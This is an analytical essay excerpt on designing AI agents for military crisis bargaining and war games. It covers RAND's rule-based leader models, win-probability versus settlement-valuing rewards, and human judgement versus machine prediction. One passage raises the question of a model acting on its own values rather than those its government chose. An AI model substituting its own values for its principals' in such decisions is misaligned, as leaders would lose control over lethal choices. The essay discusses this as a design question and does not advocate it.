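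The main weakness is that nobody could check whether the models were right. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that there had been very few superpower crises and no superpower wars, so there were no real experts whose rules the team could copy. One reviewer dismissed Ivan K as "mealy-mouthed" and unlike any Soviet leader the United States would face, while others found it very realistic. The team therefore asked only that the models usually do as well as the experienced people who run war games, and that they help analysts find out where they disagree. By April 1986, RAND had not yet used them in an applied study.

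The best reply to critics of modeling an opponent's intentions is that an analysis without those intentions still relies on an implicit model of how the opponent will behave, and that model may well be wrong. For a self-play agent, the implicit model is an enemy that wants exactly the opposite of what the agent wants.

More recently, Davis and Bracken have proposed families of models and war games that use several kinds of AI. They want these to allow for both escalation to a catastrophe that nobody wins and wars with real winners and losers. A ±1 reward can represent only the second kind of outcome. Under such a reward, the destruction of both sides must count as a win for one of them or as a draw, and a draw would make mutual destruction as good as a truce.

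Language models can now play national leaders without anyone writing thousands of rules. But their choices can depend on the language they reason in, and an analyst who dislikes a decision can't find and change the rule behind it, as RAND's analysts could. A designer could combine the two approaches by writing out each leader's aims in RAND's style, having language models play the leaders, and checking whether their decisions fit those aims.

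### Where win probability is good enough

Giving value to a settlement would be wasted effort in some tasks. Suppose two fighter aircraft meet in a war that has already begun. Each pilot wants to shoot down the other and survive, the fight is over in minutes, and neither side has anything to offer the other. Good simulators can also provide as much practice as the agent needs. In this case, win probability is a sensible objective, and the guarantees of zero-sum self-play roughly apply.

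Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument supports this up to a point. They expect machines to do best when data are plentiful and people have clearly defined what they want, as in logistics and administration. When the goal is clear but the data are poor, they consider automation risky, because a weapon may fire at the wrong target. A simulated dogfight avoids that problem because the agent is given the identity of the enemy aircraft, which it may not know in a real dogfight.

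Even in a dogfight, the designer has to decide what a draw is worth. Suppose a head-on attack wins 70% of the time and loses 30%, while a cautious approach wins 60%, loses 10%, and ends with both aircraft leaving in the other 30%. An agent that maximises its chance of winning attacks head-on. An agent that maximises wins minus losses, as AlphaZero does, chooses the cautious approach, which scores 0.5 against 0.4 for the head-on attack. A commander who is short of pilots would probably also prefer the cautious approach.

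If the same two aircraft met over a disputed border in peacetime, shooting one down could start a war, so someone who cares about more than the engagement has to decide whether to fight at all.

Win probability is also a useful input to that decision. To compare an offer of 45 with an attack, the agent in the crisis had to know that its chance of winning was 60%. Self-play in a good combat simulator could provide such an estimate, along with the likely losses. The estimate would be less reliable for a long war, where the result depends on how much each side is willing to suffer.

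### When leaders disagree or change their aims

The most serious objection to assigning values to settlements is that nobody can write down the right ones. Goldfarb and Lindsay distinguish prediction, which fills in missing information, from judgement, which decides what outcomes are worth. If people can specify their judgement in advance, a machine can apply it many times. In war they often can't, because situations are unusual, allies want different things, and soldiers and politicians disagree about what matters. Aims can also change during a war, as those of the United States did in Korea between June and October 1950.

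Lindsay applies this to the bargaining model. A state can try to gain power, reduce its costs, increase its influence or make its relations with rivals more stable, but it can't do all of these fully at once. A state that wants more influence usually has to accept a greater risk of war, and one that wants stability has to give something up. The model shows what follows from each preference, but not which one to choose. Lindsay's earlier article, *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023), adds that commercial AI works well partly because it operates among stable institutions, which war may not provide.

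This is a good argument against trusting any single set of payoffs, including the win objective's. Those payoffs depend only on winning or losing, and they leave out most of what the leaders are arguing about.

Sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. In the crisis, accepting 45 is better than attacking whenever war would cost A more than 15, so ministers who put the cost at 20, 40 and 60 can all support accepting. A designer can therefore run the agent with several sets of payoffs and ask leaders to decide only where the results differ. This won't help if one minister puts the cost at 10 and another at 20.

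Lindsay writes that AI cannot decide what is worth killing and dying for. In a narrow sense, language models already make such choices, as Claude Sonnet did when it brought up civilian deaths that Touchent's prompt never mentioned, but no government had chosen the values it applied. A more capable model would be better at predicting the results of a choice, but leaders would still have to decide whether they want it to act on its own values or on theirs.

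Goldfarb and Lindsay's answer is to have machines make predictions and people judge what to do about them. A trained agent could allow for this by taking the payoffs as an input, so that leaders could revise the value of a port or the weight given to casualties during a war without retraining the agent.

However, if an opponent, B, knows that A's leaders can easily revise their agent's aims and raise their demands at any time, it has less reason to believe that conceding will end the war. If B thinks there is a 50% chance that A will take the rest of the territory after accepting a share of 45, the deal's expected value to B falls from 55 to 27.5, which is less than the 30 it could expect from striking first. Leaders who want an agent to offer believable terms may therefore have to fix some of its aims in advance and risk regretting it later.
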